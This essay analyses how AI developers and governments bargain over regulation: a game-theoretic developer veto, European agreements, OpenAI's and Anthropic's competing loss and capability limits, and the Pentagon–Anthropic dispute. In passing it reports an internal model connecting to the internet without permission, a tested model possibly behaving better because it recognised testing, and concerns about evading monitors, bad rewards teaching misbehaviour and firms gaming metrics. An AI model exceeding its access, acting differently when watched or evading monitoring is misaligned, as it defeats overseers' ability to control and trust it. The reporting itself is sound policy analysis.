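Developers also have long-term claims on computing power. Four of OpenAI's contracts total about $710 billion over several years, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an Argentine opinion article. A government that wanted its own frontier laboratory would have to compete with such buyers or hire one of them. But the contracts also weaken OpenAI's bargaining position, because they amount to about 14 times its current annual revenue, and a company with bills that large cannot easily threaten to stop selling.

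Developers can delay a product, refuse certain uses or move to a country with looser rules. They also lobby. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Some now write their own proposals.

Governments can deny AI developers a licence, close a market to them, cut off their chips or stop buying from them. Chesterman's main example is US controls on chip exports, which limit who can train advanced models. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept the chip controls and adapted them. Both administrations had the same legal powers but used them differently. Reis suggests that governments hold back because strong companies add to national power, so states often prefer relying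 on them to constraining them.

### A developer that can block a form

The example with four agreement forms can also include state A's leading developer, which loses something under each form. As in one version of the earlier example, A's outside option is 20 and state B's is 0. The developer's loss is modest under the consortium, which hires it to do the work, and high under the inspectorate, because foreign inspectors might learn its trade secrets. The developer can block any form under which it would lose more than 9, for example by refusing to share the test results that the form depends on.

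| Agreement form (A's share, B's share) | Product of the states' gains | Cost to the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium run by A (70, 30) | 1,500 | 5 | **Chosen** |
| Agency with weighted votes (60, 40) | 1,600 | 10 | Developer blocks it |
| Mutual recognition (45, 55) | 1,375 | 4 | Available |
| Inspectorate with equal votes (30, 70) | 700 | 20 | Developer blocks it |

Nash's rule selects the weighted agency without the developer, but selects the consortium if the developer blocks the agency and the inspectorate. By blocking them, the developer moves 10 units from B to A without attending the talks.

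If A pays the developer 1, the developer's net cost falls to 9, so it no longer blocks the agency. A keeps 59, and the product of the states' gains is 39 × 40, or 1,560. This is still more than the consortium's 1,500, so the agency is again the outcome.

But A has no reason to make this payment, because it gets 70 if the agency stays blocked and 59 if it pays. The developer's veto helps A in the same way as the commitments Schelling described. B would gain from paying the developer itself, since it would get 39 instead of 30. So when a government says its companies would never tolerate a certain kind of inspection, the other side might ask what the government has offered those companies.

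The states may also be wrong about the developer's costs. If the agency really cost the developer 8, the developer would have no reason to block it, but could claim a cost of 10 and collect the payment anyway. The developer can therefore gain from knowing its own business even when its objection is not genuine.

### Companies in two European agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States took part in the talks although it is not a member. The news outlet Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States wanted the treaty to cover private companies only where a state chose to include them, while the European Commission wanted them covered from the start.

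Article 3 of the convention is a compromise. The convention's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies, but it can do so either by applying the same obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Both sides could sign because each could regulate its own companies in its own way. The compromise also left the United States with the most discretion over the leading developers, since most of them are based there. The text does not show whether the American position came from the companies, from doubts about what Congress would accept or from a general preference for light regulation.

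Developers had a more direct choice about whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The EU's AI Act already bound them, and the code gave them a recognised way to show that they complied with it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

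OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list.

Meta's refusal to sign did not exempt it from the Act, so it would have to show compliance in some other way. The EU had already set the terms, using access to its market as leverage, and the companies were choosing how to meet them. xAI's partial signature is the most informative response because it suggests that the company objected more to the rules on copyright and disclosure than to those on safety. An international agreement with separable chapters could attract developers that object to only one of them, although a developer could then avoid the chapter that restricted it most.

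### From a call for restraint to a proposed measure

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to hold back their products. The suit may fail, but competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly risk breaking competition law unless the government permits or requires the slowdown.

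The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but it did not include a common limit on AI development. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended using perplexity to measure such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions.

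A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* were always one half, the log-perplexity would be 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, and to 0.732 for an unreleased one. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

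Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on this measure, and he expected more of them at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers promise not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models. According to Mint's *Explained*, he also listed the measure's weaknesses: companies test on different text, a score does not correspond to any particular task, and it leaves out the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

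Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. Under their proposal, a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. They suggested perplexity as a measure alongside other tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

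A few hours earlier, Amodei had proposed a more demanding form. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes his plan for laws requiring risk assessments of unreleased models, independent audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Authorities could stop a company from training or releasing a model above certain thresholds if it lacked adequate safeguards. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve AI further. Amodei wanted these duties in law because one company could undo a voluntary agreement by breaking it.

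Both companies described an enforcement problem like the Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an internal model connected to the internet when it should not have, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Each would lose less from such delays if its rivals also had to accept them. But they also had a bargaining problem, because they disagreed about which measure a common rule should use, who should verify compliance and what legal force the rule should have.

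### Anthropic's technical objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and published Anthropic's loss figures in return for OpenAI's. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

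First, loss does not reflect what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this using OpenAI's models. The scores below, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
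| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable, while a maximum capability score of 140 would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5. METR also found that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, but the rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much. A government that agreed to a limit on loss could not be sure how much capability it was allowing.

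A limit on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss before the second stage, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best such models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer reduce loss would put more effort into other methods.

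Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change the final phase of the first training stage, for instance, or train towards a slightly different goal, without harming the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a worse score does not hurt the company. To get a worse capability score, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its tests. This makes capability scores harder to understate, but they also depend on how a company runs the tests. In Kaplan's own comparison, Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones.

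Kaplan's last objection is that a rule limiting only the first stage of training would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. He thinks this could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He called this result preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better because of that.

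OpenAI has a safety argument for limiting loss rather than overall capability. As loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A limit on loss would address that danger more directly. Kaplan accepted that the danger was real but expected the monitoring models to improve as well.

He proposed replacing a single limit on loss with a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, while keeping loss as an early warning. Evaluators inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having such evaluators. The evaluators matter for OpenAI's proposal too, because the company's published scores come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει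 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

Both companies revealed valuable private information while they disagreed about a standard, which is a better result than Morrow's model would suggest. Anthropic did so despite having a legal reason to stay quiet. It had just listed its shares, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, expected it to wait until restrictions on its public statements ended on 14 December. However, each company published figures that supported its own case, whereas Morrow is concerned with evidence that supports the other side's.

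### Whom each measure would bind

Neither company has said that it chose a measure for competitive reasons, and their technical arguments could be right whatever their motives. But the published scores give some idea of who would reach each limit first.

OpenAI would reach a perplexity limit of, for example, 0.70 well before Microsoft. Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and, with permission, tested a model on OpenAI's text. That model scored 0.819, while OpenAI's unreleased model scored 0.732. Microsoft publicly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its scores. Publication would suit a company that is behind on this measure, though Microsoft's AI chief gave only safety reasons for the support.

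How a limit on loss would affect Anthropic depends on whether the loss is averaged per token or per byte. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one model splits the passage into 1,200 tokens, its average loss is 0.75, and if the other splits it into 1,500, its average is 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, as Microsoft suggests, would remove this unfairness. The companies would still have to agree on which text to use, and a company that had trained on more code might want a different test from one that had trained on more books.

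Anthropic appears to be ahead on the capability index. Its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and its strongest internal model scored 186.3, while OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 176.4. A limit of 180 would already constrain Anthropic's internal models but leave GPT-6.2 Astra room to improve. Anthropic does not have a score for OpenAI's unreleased model, so OpenAI could be ahead internally.

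On these figures, each company has proposed a measure that might restrict it early. That counts against the simplest accusation, that each wants a rule to restrain only its rivals, but it does not rule out subtler motives. The company in front might welcome a limit that stops others from overtaking it, and a company that expects to improve through reinforcement learning would give up less under a limit on loss. The first number that either company proposes will be better evidence of its intentions. With OpenAI already at 0.732, a limit of 0.70 could restrict it soon, while a limit of 0.50 might not for years.

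Thresholds based on computing power, which many laws use, would bind Anthropic less than outsiders had assumed. The company disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single training run. Still, Anthropic has asked lawmakers since June to lower it to 10²⁵, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, as well as those of smaller competitors.

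Amodei's proposals may hurt smaller companies most. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the proposals "regulatory capture" because audits and assessments are fixed costs that large developers can afford. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's current revenue of about $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company that brought in $100 million. Exempting less capable models would reduce this problem, but Axios reports that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

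A limit on the most capable models would also affect countries differently. Developers that are behind could keep improving until they reached it, so Chinese developers could catch up with American ones, at least on the measure the limit uses. The kind of freeze studied in several formal models would instead preserve the leader's advantage. A US government that insists on staying ahead could therefore reject a common limit that its own developers support.

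ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate AI alone without necessarily losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. If this is right, the United States has a better alternative to a treaty than many American officials assume. It could get some of the safety benefit by regulating alone, and would have less reason to accept China's terms for a treaty.

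### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest recent test of state power over a developer was a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work.

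In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

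The majority's reasoning matters for bargaining because a developer's control over its model is one of its main strengths. That control lets the company refuse a use or attach conditions to a sale. If courts let the government treat it as a danger, a developer that tries to set conditions could lose the customer altogether.

The case also shows the limits of procurement as leverage. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company raised about $81 billion from investors in November, less than two months after the appeals ruling. Losing defence work evidently did not threaten its survival. A smaller company, or one that depended on military contracts, would have had much more reason to give in. The dispute was also about how the government could use a model. To limit what a company develops, a government would probably need licensing powers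 or control over chips.

### Rule-makers or companies under rules?

Those who think developers shape the rules can point out that in November 2026 companies suggested the measure, the waiting period and the evaluators, and that the White House accord was voluntary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for outside evaluators, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

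This objection is stronger against OpenAI's plan than against Amodei's second essay, which appeared two months after Karpf wrote and proposes letting authorities block training. Chesterman's evidence still supports the wider point. When he wrote, even the US government's review of frontier models before release was voluntary, and it relied on classified tests. A government has little basis for writing its own terms if it learns about a model from the developer and cannot compel answers.

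The opposite view is that companies act within limits that governments set and can tighten. American developers cannot freely choose their customers, choose which chips to use abroad or agree on a common pace without legal risk. The Pentagon excluded one of the leading developers from its supply chain, and the EU bound Meta whether or not it signed the code. On this view, developers seem powerful in 2026 because Washington has mostly chosen not to regulate them. The change in policy on exports of model weights fits this explanation well, since one administration imposed a limit and the next removed it.

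The two views are easier to reconcile when applied to particular governments. The United States and China can compel the developers on their territory, so the companies' influence there depends on persuasion and on the state's wish to keep them strong. The EU cannot compel most of the leading developers, but it can set conditions for access to its market. Kenya and Norway, which both supported the September call for an international institution, can do much less. For countries like these, an agreement that provided for access to developers' models and data would be worth more than a vote in an agency that needed the companies' permission for that access.
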